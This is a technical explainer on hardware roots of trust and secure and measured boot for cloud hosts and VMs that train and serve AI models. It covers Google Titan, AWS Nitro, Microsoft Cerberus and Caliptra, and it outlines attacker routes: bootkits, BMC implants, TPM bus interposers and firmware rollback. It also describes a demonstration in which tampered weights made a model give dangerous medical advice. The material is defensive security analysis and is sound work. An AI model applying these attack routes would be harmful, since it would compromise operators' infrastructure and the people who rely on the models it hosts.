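# Hardware root of trust for cloud virtual machines: secure boot and measured boot for AI training and serving hosts

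## How a cloud AI server starts, and where the start can be tampered with

A server that trains or serves an AI model runs a series of smaller programs before it loads the model. Each program prepares part of the machine, loads the next one and hands over control, so anyone who alters an early program can interfere with all the later ones. Checks on this series begin from a hardware root of trust, usually a small security chip. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) defines a root of trust as a component that performs security functions and is assumed to behave correctly. No earlier component checks the root, and a fault in it can undermine every check that follows.

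Secure Boot and measured boot both build on the hardware root of trust. Secure Boot stops boot code from running if it lacks a trusted signature, and measured boot records what ran so that someone can inspect the record later. Both matter to operators of AI machines because those machines hold model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training data and training code.

Many organizations rent this hardware from a cloud provider. The provider owns the physical server, or host, and runs a hypervisor, which is software that divides the host into isolated virtual machines (VMs). The customer gets a VM, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, known as the guest. A rented GPU server therefore starts twice, first as a physical machine under the provider's control and then as a virtual one under the customer's.

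### From power-on to the training program

Google documents its own boot sequence, and other large providers follow a broadly similar order with different chips. In Google's servers, a security chip named Titan acts first. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Titan sits between the flash memory that holds the boot code and the devices that start from it, including the main processor and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators control the server remotely. Titan takes a hash of the host's firmware, the low-level code stored on the machine, before that firmware runs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

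The host's firmware runs next. On most servers it follows the UEFI standard. It sets up memory and attached devices, then finds an operating system to start, on a disk or over the network. It loads the hypervisor or a kernel (the core of an operating system), and the provider's management programs run on top. Google Cloud describes four layers in its production machines as of May 2024: the chip, the boot firmware, the system software and the programs above it. Each layer measures the next, usually by taking its hash, before handing over control. If the measurements match what Google intended, the host can decrypt the credentials it needs to communicate with other machines. If they don't match, the host receives no work until an automated repair restores the right software.

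No customer code has run yet. When a customer starts a VM, the hypervisor assigns it processor time, memory and one or more GPUs, then runs a second UEFI firmware that exists only as software. Google also builds this VM firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*, Google verifies the firmware's signature whether or not the customer has turned on Secure Boot. The VM firmware loads a bootloader, a small program that finds and starts the guest's kernel. On Linux, the bootloader commonly has two stages, and the first is a signed program called shim.

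The kernel then starts the guest operating system and loads its drivers. The GPU driver usually comes from outside the official operating system distribution, yet part of it runs inside the kernel with full kernel privileges. The training program starts last. It reads its data, loads weights or a saved checkpoint into GPU memory, and begins training.

### The provider's chain and the customer's chain

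Engineers call such a series of checks a chain of trust, and a rented GPU server has two of them. The host chain runs from the security chip to the hypervisor, and the provider decides which firmware and hypervisor versions count as good. Google sends the evidence from this chain to its internal credential system. The VM chain starts at the VM firmware and covers the bootloader and kernel. The customer decides whether to enforce signatures in this chain and which extra signing keys to accept.

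The VM chain needs a safe place for its records. On a physical computer, that place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component. Zimmerman (2018) describes its functions in *Virtual Trusted Platform Module for Shielded VMs*. A TPM generates keys and keeps its root keys inside. Software can add measurements to its platform configuration registers (PCRs) but cannot remove them. The TPM can sign the register values so that a remote server can check them. It can also seal a secret, commonly a disk encryption key, by encrypting it so that it can be decrypted only when the registers hold specified values.

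A VM has no physical TPM chip of its own, so it gets a virtual TPM (vTPM), a program on the host that looks to the guest like the physical chip. Zimmerman, a software engineer at Google, said that while the VM runs, the vTPM's contents sit in plain text in the host's memory, as does the rest of the VM's memory. Ordinary processor protections stop the guest from accessing those contents, even if an intruder has full rights in the guest, but they don't stop the host. *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) calls the vTPM the root of trust for Google's VMs and adds that isolation backed by Titan protects it. That protection matters because the vTPM is software and can be trusted only as much as the host it runs on.

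An auditor who verifies one chain therefore learns little about the other. An infected bootloader inside a guest leaves the host's measurements unchanged. A compromised hypervisor could read the VM's memory or rewrite the vTPM's registers while the guest's record stayed clean. Even the first entry in that record, which covers the VM firmware, depends on the provider. According to Google Cloud, the register reflects a version and the memory encryption technology in use. The customer therefore has no hash of the firmware code to compare. Confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the hypervisor from reading it, reduce this dependence on the provider.

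### One changed bootloader, two outcomes

An intruder could replace the bootloader of a training VM with a version that behaves normally but also loads a hidden module into the kernel.

The swap fails if Secure Boot is on, because Secure Boot checks the bootloader's digital signature. The maker of a bootloader signs its hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the maker signed exactly this file. The VM firmware stores the accepted keys. The altered copy has a different hash, so the old signature no longer matches and the boot stops. On Google's service, the training node doesn't start, and the VM's console log shows "Security Violation".

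Measured boot alone would let the altered copy run. The code that loads the bootloader hashes it, adds the hash to a register and passes control to it, so the hidden module can run. D'Onghia and Lioy draw the same contrast and say that measured boot accumulates a list of measurements but enforces nothing. The intruder cannot withdraw the entry, though, because the earlier code wrote it before the new bootloader executed. The record has an effect only if something checks it. If the operator has sealed the disk key to the expected values, the disk stays locked, and if a monitoring service compares the registers with a known good boot, it raises an alert.

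Secure Boot accepts an old bootloader with a genuine signature and a known security hole unless someone has revoked it. Measured boot records a hash for that bootloader that differs from the expected one, so operators have good reason to use both. However, Strzelczyk and Eidelman note that Secure Boot is off by default on Google's Compute Engine, and that once a customer enables it, a manually installed GPU driver will fail to load unless the customer has signed it with an accepted key.

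The boot monitoring that Google Cloud describes also ends well before the training program starts. It has an early part, from the VM firmware to the bootloader, and a late part, from the bootloader until the kernel takes control.

### Who could tamper, and at which stage

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It places attacks on firmware among the most significant threats. Firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges, many ordinary security tools don't cover it, and malicious code in it can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. The NIST analysis and the attacker list in Google's Titanium document suggest the following map.

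| Attacker | Earliest stage within reach | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder with administrator rights in the VM | Bootloader, kernel and GPU driver on the VM's disk | That VM, from its next restart |
| Customer's own cloud administrator | VM settings and boot image, before the VM firmware runs | Any VM the account controls |
| Another tenant who escapes a VM | The running hypervisor | Every VM on that host |
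| Provider insider with remote access | Host firmware and hypervisor, through updates | Possibly many hosts |
| Person with physical access | Flash chips, buses and connectors | The hosts within reach |
| Supplier | Any chip or firmware, before delivery | Every machine with the part |

An intruder who already has administrator rights in a VM can usually read the weights without touching the boot process, but changing the bootloader helps them keep their access and stay hidden. Strzelczyk and Eidelman explain that a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system, gains kernel-level control before any security software starts, hides by intercepting system calls and comes back after each reboot. Over a training run of several weeks, a bootkit would let the intruder copy every checkpoint, alter batches of training data or edit the training code while the logs looked normal.

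Zimmerman argues that a sealed disk key prevents such an intruder from persisting across reboots, since a compromised system produces different register values at the next boot and cannot unlock the disk. The argument holds for components that measured boot covers, but a malicious startup script or an altered training library can survive a reboot because it changes none of the boot measurements described so far.

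The customer's own cloud administrator can tamper with the boot process without logging in to the VM. Anyone with permission to edit VM settings can turn Secure Boot off, and Google's troubleshooting advice for a failed boot includes turning it off temporarily. An administrator who builds boot images can add a personal signing certificate to the accepted list, the same step that lets legitimate GPU drivers load. Resetting the stored baseline makes an altered boot look like the expected one. Google's logs record changes to these settings and to the baseline, so the threat depends on who holds the permissions and whether anyone independent reads the logs.

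Another tenant must first escape its container or VM. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such attacks can reach the host or neighboring memory. From the hypervisor, an attacker could read the weights and vTPM secrets of every ordinary VM on the machine. The host chain limits how long this access lasts. If the attacker alters the host's boot software to stay there, the measurements should no longer match at the next restart, and the host should lose its credentials. A boot check cannot detect an attacker who changes only the running hypervisor's memory.

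A tenant may also be able to escape its own workload through the GPU. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reported in May that two research teams had independently taken over host machines through NVIDIA Ampere-generation cards. Rowhammer attacks access memory so intensively that bits in neighboring rows flip. In this case, flips in GPU memory led to full control of the CPU's memory. The attack works only if the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts what memory a device can reach, is disabled. Schneier says this is the default BIOS setting. Clouds that attach GPUs directly to VMs normally rely on the IOMMU to confine the GPUs, so the attack is probably a greater threat to bare-metal and self-managed servers.

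Bare-metal customers rent a whole server without a hypervisor, so a malicious customer doesn't have to escape one to reach the hardware. Google Cloud lists the risk that such a customer scans every peripheral for a vulnerable component, hides malicious code in it and attacks the next tenant. In 2019 researchers at the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed similar attacks, called Cloudborne, in which an implant in BMC firmware persisted from one tenant to the next.

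Provider insiders can log in to hosts with their own credentials or push firmware images. In one variant on Google's list, an insider installs an older firmware version with a known vulnerability and then exploits it remotely. The older image may still have a valid signature, so the host chain has to check the version as well as the signer. Guo and Tomlinson extend the term "insider" to autonomous AI agents that work inside the data center.

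An attacker with physical access to the machine has more options, many of which do not involve the boot process. They can pull a drive, tap a network cable, or chill a memory module and carry it away with its contents still readable. Boot checks do not detect these attacks, so encryption has to protect the data. Other physical attacks do affect the boot process, such as attaching a debugging tool to the motherboard or rewriting its firmware. Google Cloud also considers an attacker who places a device on the wires between the processor and Titan to capture the decrypted credential. In 2024, it described the defense against this attack as still in development.

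Suppliers have the first chance to tamper with a server. A compromised manufacturer can ship malicious firmware, or someone can install it while the server is in transit. TechTarget's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) adds the risk of counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. A root of trust can expose altered firmware if the buyer knows the correct hash. It offers far less protection against malicious firmware that the manufacturer signed, and none if the root of trust is itself malicious. The draft from Guo and Tomlinson describes real attacks on software supply chains, including a malicious package that targeted the PyTorch machine learning framework in December 2022, but none on hardware supply chains.

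### What control below the operating system is worth

The BMC is the best target for several of these attackers. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a BMC runs independently of the host's operating system and can change BIOS settings, install firmware updates and control how the machine boots. Known weaknesses include leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces and routes from the BMC into the host. An attacker who takes over the BMC can therefore reach the UEFI firmware remotely, which otherwise requires full access to the server. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, warns that an attacker who compromises one can maintain access in ways that are difficult or even impossible to detect. Eclypsium argues that a BMC backdoor on a DGX server could control all the software on it, including language models, their training data and their results. Eclypsium sells tools that check firmware,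 so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the threat, but its claim is consistent with the BMC powers that NIST describes.

An October 2026 demonstration suggests what this kind of access could do to a model in use. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as joint work with NVIDIA on how compromised infrastructure could affect a model without being visible to traditional security controls. The Chinese-language news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two results. By altering weights remotely, the researchers raised the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other scenario, a tampered model advised a person with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium put the time needed at under a minute.

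According to a report quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), a component with enough privilege can change a model's weights in memory after the model has loaded and the usual verification has finished. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that strong memory access protections block this route. The two positions are compatible, because the demonstration concerns what privileged access makes possible, while NVIDIA's reply concerns how hard that access is to get. Boot protection helps make it harder to get.

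Guo and Tomlinson also describe a "trust dilemma" on shared infrastructure. Users want their data to stay private, model owners want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and operators need protection from hostile tenants. The two boot chains help these parties unequally. The operator benefits most from the host chain, which shows whether a machine that a tenant may have attacked has restarted on known software. A model owner who rents a VM can check the VM chain but largely has to trust the provider about the host chain. A user who sends prompts to someone else's model normally sees neither chain.

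The draft offers little practical guidance. It gives no likelihoods and has only one paragraph on hardware roots of trust, which it describes as immutable and effective against UEFI attacks. Google Cloud is more cautious about its own chip, Titan. It acknowledges that Titan's firmware can contain bugs and has a procedure for recovering from them.

### Known cases

As of early December 2026, no boot-level compromise of an AI training host appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence of safety, because implants at this level hide from the tools most operators use, and a provider that found one might not announce it. Strzelczyk and Eidelman cite Google's threat intelligence group and European and US government agencies as having observed bootkits and rootkits in current attacks, though on computers in general.

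Public evidence of boot attacks on these machines consists of flaws and demonstrations. The most serious recent flaw is in the network-boot code of EDK II, the open-source base of most vendors' UEFI firmware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported that AI models at the two companies had found it independently. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), an attacker with network access to a server during a network boot can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed buffer. This is certain to cause a crash, while running code also requires knowing the exact firmware build. Google's engineers booted an unsigned operating system this way with Secure Boot still on. Servers are exposed while someone provisions or reimages them. By December 2 there were no reports of real attacks,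 but exploit code was reportedly public and most servers were still waiting for their firmware update.

The known attacks on AI machines took easier routes than tampering with the boot process. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described intruders who entered through an exposed job agent of Ray, a framework that distributes AI work across machines. A machine that passes every boot check can still accept a job from an outsider through an open port. The intruders installed cryptocurrency miners and hid the load on the GPUs with a rootkit and a modified NVIDIA monitoring library.

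## How a security chip verifies the physical host and gives it an identity

The security chip at the start of the host chain must check the boot firmware and hold a key that identifies the individual server to other machines. Google has described its chip, Titan, in unusual detail. *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes it as a low-power microcontroller with its own processor, memory, random number generator and encryption hardware.

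### Power-on, step by step

Titan sits on the SPI bus, the set of slow, simple wires over which the CPU reads its boot firmware from a flash chip. It can read every byte of the firmware first and can block the CPU's access to it. The same arrangement can protect a machine learning accelerator. When the power comes on, Titan and the host go through seven steps:

1. Titan holds the CPU in reset, a state in which the CPU executes nothing. Titan's own processor meanwhile starts from its boot ROM, a small program that the factory builds into the chip and that nobody can change afterwards.
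2. Titan runs a self-test to detect tampering with its memory, including the ROM.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware, which sits in rewritable memory. It also mixes the identity of that firmware into the chip's keys, so different firmware gets different keys.
4. The boot ROM loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the host's boot firmware. The CPU cannot read the flash chip until this check succeeds.
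6. Titan releases the CPU from reset, and the host starts to boot.
7. The host's firmware sets up the machine and may load further boot images. It can measure those images and send the measurements to Titan.

Steps 3 and 5 block code with a bad signature, as Secure Boot does. In step 7, Titan only collects measurements, and a bad measurement has no effect until the host needs its credentials.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, which means that it can identify the boot firmware and operating system a machine runs, starting with the first instruction. The CPU has to wait in reset because otherwise the first program to run could report a false hash for itself and everything it loads. On CPUs that accept microcode updates, which patch how the processor carries out instructions, Google also knows which updates the CPU fetched before that first instruction.

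Firmware can be identified and still be unsafe. A correctly signed build containing the 18-year-old network-boot flaw would pass step 5 until the provider withdrew that version.

Titan checks the signature again whenever someone tries to write new firmware to the flash chip. An intruder with full control of the host's operating system therefore cannot install a firmware backdoor or stop the machine from booting by overwriting its firmware with junk.

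### An identity from the factory

Other machines can rely on Titan's checks only if they can distinguish a real Titan chip from an imitation. Google gives each chip its identity during manufacturing, in a secure room at the contractor that packages and tests the chips. The process is fully automatic, and nobody is in the room while it runs.

An automated handler connects each new chip to a Scribe, another Titan chip that runs the procedure. The Scribe sends provisioning firmware to the new chip, which checks it with a public key in its ROM. The new chip then generates a random secret and burns it into its fuses, memory cells that can be written only once. All of the chip's later keys derive from this secret, which the Scribe never receives.

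The new chip next derives a key pair and puts the public key in a document called the personalization manifest. A key built into the chip's circuit design authenticates the manifest, the Scribe signs it, and Google stores it in a registry. When a server joins the production network, Google's systems look up its Titan chip's public key in the registry. A counterfeit chip could present a genuine chip's public key, but it couldn't produce matching signatures without the secret in the genuine chip's fuses.

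A thief with a working Scribe could sign manifests for fake chips. To prevent this, the Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, and must fetch an encrypted copy from a Google service every time it starts. Google creates that copy when it registers the Scribe, in a procedure that requires several authorized people.

*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) says that the manufacturing process stores each chip's unique keying material in the registry, which a reader could take to mean that Google keeps copies of the secrets. The 2025 account instead describes a registry of manifests with public keys. The difference matters to an auditor because someone who copied a registry of public keys could not impersonate a server. Someone who could add entries, however, might still enroll a fake chip.

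Savagaonkar and Porter also describe how this identity can help protect logs from insiders. Titan can tie log messages to a counter that only goes up and sign the combination. An administrator with full rights on the machine then cannot alter or delete an entry without detection.

### From identity to a working credential

The machine credential that a server needs in Google's network consists of a key pair and a certificate for it from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic. Google Cloud describes how the company seals this credential to the software that the server should boot, in five steps:

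1. Google's machine automation starts a software update and passes the intended versions to the credential service.
2. The credential service asks the server's Titan for a sealing key that Titan will use only if the server boots those versions.
3. The service compares the policy attached to the returned key with the intended versions. If they match, it issues a certified credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
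5. The server stores the encrypted credential on its disk, and Titan decrypts it at later boots if the measurements satisfy the policy.

Without the comparison in step 3, a tampered server could return a key with a looser policy and receive a credential that any software could unlock.

If a host has a working credential, that is therefore indirect evidence that it booted correctly, which Google calls implicit attestation. Other machines only need to do an ordinary certificate check and don't have to look at any measurements.

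The evidence covers only the last boot, so an intruder who takes over the running system afterwards may be able to use the credential until someone revokes it. It is also valid only if nobody has copied the credential after Titan decrypted it. A copy of the encrypted file is useless on another server because only the original Titan can decrypt it.

Google also checks some machines directly. Many of its newer servers contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main CPU and another for a network card with its own processor. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that the job scheduler sends each root of trust a challenge with a fresh random number, which stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. The scheduler compares the signed replies with a policy for that machine. The policy lists the exact chips the machine should contain, their firmware and the expected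 measurements for each boot stage.

The BMC may carry these messages. A compromised BMC could block a reply and make the machine fail verification, but it could not forge a signature. If all the replies match, the machine gets short-lived credentials for its job.

Most failures come from bugs in software rollouts. Google stops a rollout if failures rise. Automatic repair keeps a large fleet running, but a rare attack could look like a faulty update, so an auditor should ask what evidence Google saves before it reinstalls the software.

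### Recovering from a vulnerable kernel

Suppose Google's servers run kernel A, researchers find a security hole in it, and Google releases a corrected kernel B. Kernel A's signature is still valid, so a signature check alone would still accept it.

Google therefore issues a new credential to every server, seals it to a policy that only kernel B satisfies, and revokes the old credentials. If an intruder blocks the update on one server and restarts it with kernel A, Titan won't decrypt the new credential, and other machines reject the old one. The server gets no jobs or user data until it boots kernel B.

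Revoking the old credential is as important as setting the new policy, because a server with kernel A can still decrypt that credential. Google uses the same method for flaws in boot firmware. Titan can also refuse to install firmware versions that Google has withdrawn, which stops a malicious insider or careless engineer from reinstalling a vulnerable version.

### Recovering from a flaw in Titan itself

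A flaw in Titan's own firmware is harder to repair, because Titan enforces the sealing policy. An attacker who controls the firmware could ignore the policy and decrypt the credential. Google therefore ties Titan's keys to its firmware version.

Google signs each firmware image together with a security version number and raises the number when an update fixes a vulnerability. At power-on, Titan's bootloader checks the signature, reads the number and passes it to the hardware that derives the keys. Firmware with version X can obtain the keys for version X and lower versions, but not higher ones.

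A chain of hashes is one simple way to get this property. The chip starts with a secret key for the highest version it will ever support and hashes each key to get the one for the version below, so K₆ = H(K₇), K₅ = H(K₆) and so on. Firmware version 6 receives K₆ and can calculate the key for every earlier version. To get K₇, it would have to reverse the hash function, which is infeasible.

If version 6 has a serious flaw, Google releases version 7 and seals new credentials with K₇. An attacker can still reinstall a genuine, signed copy of version 6 and exploit it, but this yields only K₆ and the keys for earlier versions, which can't unlock the new credentials. Version 7 can still read everything that earlier versions sealed. If a server can use its new credential, Google can tell that the server's Titan chip has booted the corrected firmware.

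The scheme cannot repair flaws in the boot ROM or the circuits, which are fixed at manufacture. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, point out that such flaws persist in every deployed device. Because nobody can change these parts, they are the best starting point for trust, but they must be correct before manufacturing begins.

### How AWS anchors its hosts

AWS puts its root of trust on a separate card, the Nitro Controller. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the controller manages the rest of the server and stores the firmware for all of it on an encrypted drive. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and extends the controller's control to the CPUs on that board. Slides by AWS (2026) call the chip the hardware root of trust, but *The components of the Nitro System*, which is more technical, gives that role to the controller, which commands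 the chip.

The controller starts from its own boot ROM and checks each early stage of its firmware. A TPM locks the keys for the next part of the boot. If the firmware has changed, the keys stay locked and the server goes out of service. Otherwise, the controller verifies the BIOS, the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware. It instructs the Nitro Security Chip to release the CPUs and the BMC from reset only after verifying them.

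Up to this point the sequence resembles Titan's, but the controller also supplies the hypervisor, which the main board reads from what looks like a read-only boot drive. While the server runs, the Nitro Security Chip intercepts attempts to write to the firmware chips. This matters most on bare-metal servers, because it stops the customer's CPUs from updating firmware and so blocks one route to a Cloudborne-style implant. Google handles the same risk by fully power-cycling the server between bare-metal customers and confirming the expected measurements during the cycle.

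AWS can also replace a running hypervisor without restarting the server or its VMs. This lets AWS deliver security fixes quickly, but after such an update, the hypervisor in memory is no longer the one checked at power-on. Trust in the hypervisor then depends on the update's signature and on AWS's control over who can produce signed updates.

### How Microsoft anchors its hosts

Microsoft combines a security chip with a central checking service. *Project Cerberus* describes a chip that compares firmware with a list of authorized versions. The chip measures the host, the BMC and peripherals such as network cards. Each Cerberus chip has its own identity and a certificate that chains to a Microsoft certificate authority.

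A TPM records the rest of the host's boot. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains that a Host Attestation Service in each Azure cluster examines this record before the host may handle customer data. The service confirms that Secure Boot is on, that the lists of allowed and forbidden signatures are correct, and that debugging is off. It also checks the policy on which drivers may run in the kernel. A host that passes receives credentials sealed to its TPM's register values, much as Google seals credentials with Titan.

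Microsoft handles failures differently from Google. When a host fails a check, Microsoft cuts off its communications and starts an incident investigation, and the host can return only after staff have analyzed the cause. This takes longer than automatic reinstallation but is more likely to preserve traces of an attack.

Microsoft's design is changing. *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (2025) names Azure Boost, a separate processor that takes management work off the host CPU, as the security controller. It also introduces Hydra, a BMC design with a built-in root of trust, and doesn't mention Cerberus. Customers who rely on Microsoft's description of Cerberus should therefore ask which design protects the GPU hosts they use.

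### Attacks on the wires between the CPU and the chip

An attacker with physical access to the wires between the CPU and a separate security chip can attach an interposer, a small device that reads, changes or drops the signals. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* (2018) demonstrated an interposer that undermined TPM-based measured boot, attestation and sealed storage. In *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, Hand, who works on the firmware for Google's Titan security chip, put the cost of the equipment for modern servers at under $30.

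The simplest attack hides a malicious kernel. The bootloader hashes the kernel and sends the hash to the TPM, but the interposer drops the message and sends the hash of a good kernel instead. The TPM's registers then hold the expected values, so the TPM releases secrets it should have kept locked.

Encrypting the connection stops the attacker from changing individual messages, but the attacker can still get around it. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, describes two ways in its draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026). In one, the attacker diverts the true measurements to a second TPM, sends good values to the real one, and then switches the real one back in. In the other, the attacker triggers the TPM's reset line while the server keeps running, which clears the registers so that false values can be entered.

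An attacker may not need physical access. According to the draft, some boards already have programmable chips on the connection between the CPU and the TPM. An attacker who took over such a chip remotely could use it as an interposer.

Because Titan is a separate chip, a device inserted between it and the CPU (an interposer) could supply different firmware after Titan has approved the version in flash. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust, says that reasonably skilled attackers with physical access can use SPI interposers to bypass a separate chip's checks.

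The remedy is to put a root of trust in the same package as the CPU, where the attacker would have to open the chip to reach the connection. The Trusted Computing Group's draft keeps the separate TPM but ties it to this integrated root of trust:

1. The integrated root of trust measures the boot firmware inside the processor package.
2. It derives a key from its device secret and that measurement. Different firmware produces a different key, and the key's certificate shows the measurement.
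3. The firmware reads the TPM's public identity key. The integrated root of trust adds it to the derivation and to the certificate.
4. The firmware uses the resulting key to open a protected session with the TPM, and the TPM can lock secrets to that key.
5. If a message goes missing or arrives altered, the firmware makes the key unusable until the next restart.
6. A remote verifier checks the certificate to confirm that the right firmware ran and that the right TPM received its measurements.

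Each step counters part of the attack. An attacker who feeds compromised firmware to the CPU now gets a different key, which can't unlock any of the secrets. If the attacker diverts messages to a second TPM, the certificate contains that TPM's identity. To guard against a false reset, the early firmware places a marker in the TPM and then gives up the only key that could recreate it. Any reset erases the marker.

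The draft's preferred option is simpler and records all measurements in the integrated root of trust, so none of them has to cross the board. In either case, the attacker may still be able to run bad firmware. Integration prevents the attacker from hiding it, but someone still has to check the evidence.

The draft excludes several attacks, including opening the chip package, stealing the root secrets, reading memory directly and exploiting unknown bugs in approved firmware. It also excludes tampering with the link between CPUs in multi-CPU servers, a common design for GPU servers. The draft was still open for public comment in May 2026 and carried a warning not to design products from it. But according to Google's 2025 description of Titan, newer installations already reduce the risk with integrated roots of trust, a step beyond the plans Google described in 2024.

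### Caliptra, a root of trust inside the processor

Caliptra is the main open design for an integrated root of trust. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). Manufacturers build it into a larger chip, such as a CPU, GPU or network processor, as a block of about 1.6 million logic gates. Google Cloud uses it alongside Titan. Caliptra identifies and measures what runs inside each chip package, and Titan controls the board's firmware and firmware updates.

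Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. It checks and measures its own firmware. In Caliptra's original mode, the rest of the chip's boot code hashes each program and stores the hash in Caliptra before running the program. Caliptra can sign these measurements but leaves the decision about bad firmware to other components. Version 2 added a second mode in which Caliptra also authorizes the firmware for the rest of the chip.

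Caliptra can hold at most eight measurements before its main firmware starts. If the chip sends more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next full restart. This is inconvenient, but safer than issuing an incomplete report that could omit an important program.

The chip's maker certifies a permanent identity key during manufacturing. Anyone who obtained the factory secret could impersonate the chip, so a later owner can burn additional random values into two 16-byte slots. This gives the chip a second identity that the factory secret alone cannot reproduce. The owner must register this new identity carefully, because a thief who has the factory secret can also sign a forged one. The factory key's signature is therefore not enough to prove that the second identity is genuine.

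Caliptra also mixes the chip's security settings into its keys. If someone enables a debugging mode that exposes memory, the keys change and the certificate shows the change. The maker and the owner each sign the firmware. In a cloud, the owner is usually the provider, so a customer who rents a VM holds neither signing key. A successful host boot does not show that a particular accelerator's firmware passes such checks.

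### What a customer can verify

The four designs differ less in what they check than in how much of it an outsider can examine.

| Design | What it checks | Who holds the keys | What is open to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Its own firmware and the host's boot firmware; later stages through sealed credentials | Google signs firmware and certifies machines | Google's descriptions |
| Nitro | The controller's firmware, BIOS, BMC and other system firmware | AWS controls the firmware; a TPM locks each server's boot keys | AWS's descriptions, service terms and outside reports |
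| Cerberus with Host Attestation Service | Host, BMC and peripheral firmware; boot settings and driver policy | Microsoft certifies each Cerberus chip | Microsoft's descriptions and project material on GitHub |
| Caliptra | Its own firmware; measurements from the rest of the chip | The chip's maker and its owner | Source code, test results and reviews; signed measurements if the provider passes them on |

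Google, AWS and Microsoft send evidence from their hosts to their own internal services. Customers have to trust that those services apply the right policy, that the signing keys are safe and that nobody approves a malicious update. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* says that every change needs review and approval by several people and a staged rollout. This is a sensible control against a single rogue employee, but customers cannot observe it. AWS also writes its limits on operator access into its service terms, which gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them but no technical way to check.

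Outside review provides some further assurance. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, set up a program in which approved reviewers examine firmware and issue endorsements that others can verify. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra to check, among other things, whether an attacker could bypass firmware checks or silently drop measurements.

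AWS has applied mathematical proof to a later part of the host chain, the hypervisor component that keeps VMs apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this component and proofs that it protects VMs' data from being read or modified. The proofs assume that the hardware and compiler work correctly, and they cover the main operations for starting, running and stopping a VM. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. The component runs on instances with AWS's Graviton5 processors, so the proofs don't cover a GPU server built around a different CPU.

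Open source allows much closer inspection. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search the code of Caliptra and two other open root-of-trust projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. There may be fewer distinct bugs, because the count doesn't merge repeated findings from separate runs. The count also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access.

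In an earlier Caliptra bug, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the necessary privileges, which could let an attacker read or write memory through the root of trust. Such bugs can matter to cloud hosts because Caliptra is already in production use and Google Cloud lists OpenTitan among the open-source projects behind its Titan chips. These bugs are not evidence that open designs are worse than closed ones, because few outsiders can search the firmware of a closed design like Nitro, and a short public list of bugs may only reflect that.

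Published source code also doesn't prove that the chip in the server matches it. The Caliptra specification leaves secure manufacturing to the companies that build the chips, and customers cannot look inside a processor to check, so they have to rely on the maker's certificate. Customers may eventually get a more direct role. The program that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for the Open Compute Project's October summit included a session by Google and AMD engineers on how data-center operators and their tenants can provision device identities.

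## Turning on Secure Boot for virtual machines with GPUs

Customers decide whether their VMs enforce boot signatures. A GPU complicates the choice because its driver often lacks a signature that the guest's kernel accepts, so the main work is signing drivers and managing keys. NVIDIA's *System Capabilities Supported by vGPU* describes Secure Boot's effect on performance as minimal, though booting may take slightly longer.

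### How UEFI decides what may run

The VM's firmware stores four variables for Secure Boot. The US National Security Agency (NSA) defines them in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025):

| Variable | Contents | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate | Who may change the KEK, db and dbx |
| Key exchange key (KEK) | One or more certificates | Who may change db and dbx |
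| db | Certificates and file hashes | Which boot files may run |
| dbx | Certificates and file hashes | Which boot files may not run |

The firmware checks dbx first and blocks the file if its hash or signer is there, even if db also lists the signer. Otherwise the file needs a match in db, so the firmware also blocks files in neither list. The PK and KEK protect the two lists and aren't used to check boot files. An intruder with administrator rights in the guest can submit a request to add a certificate to db, but the firmware rejects it unless the holder of the PK or a KEK has signed it.

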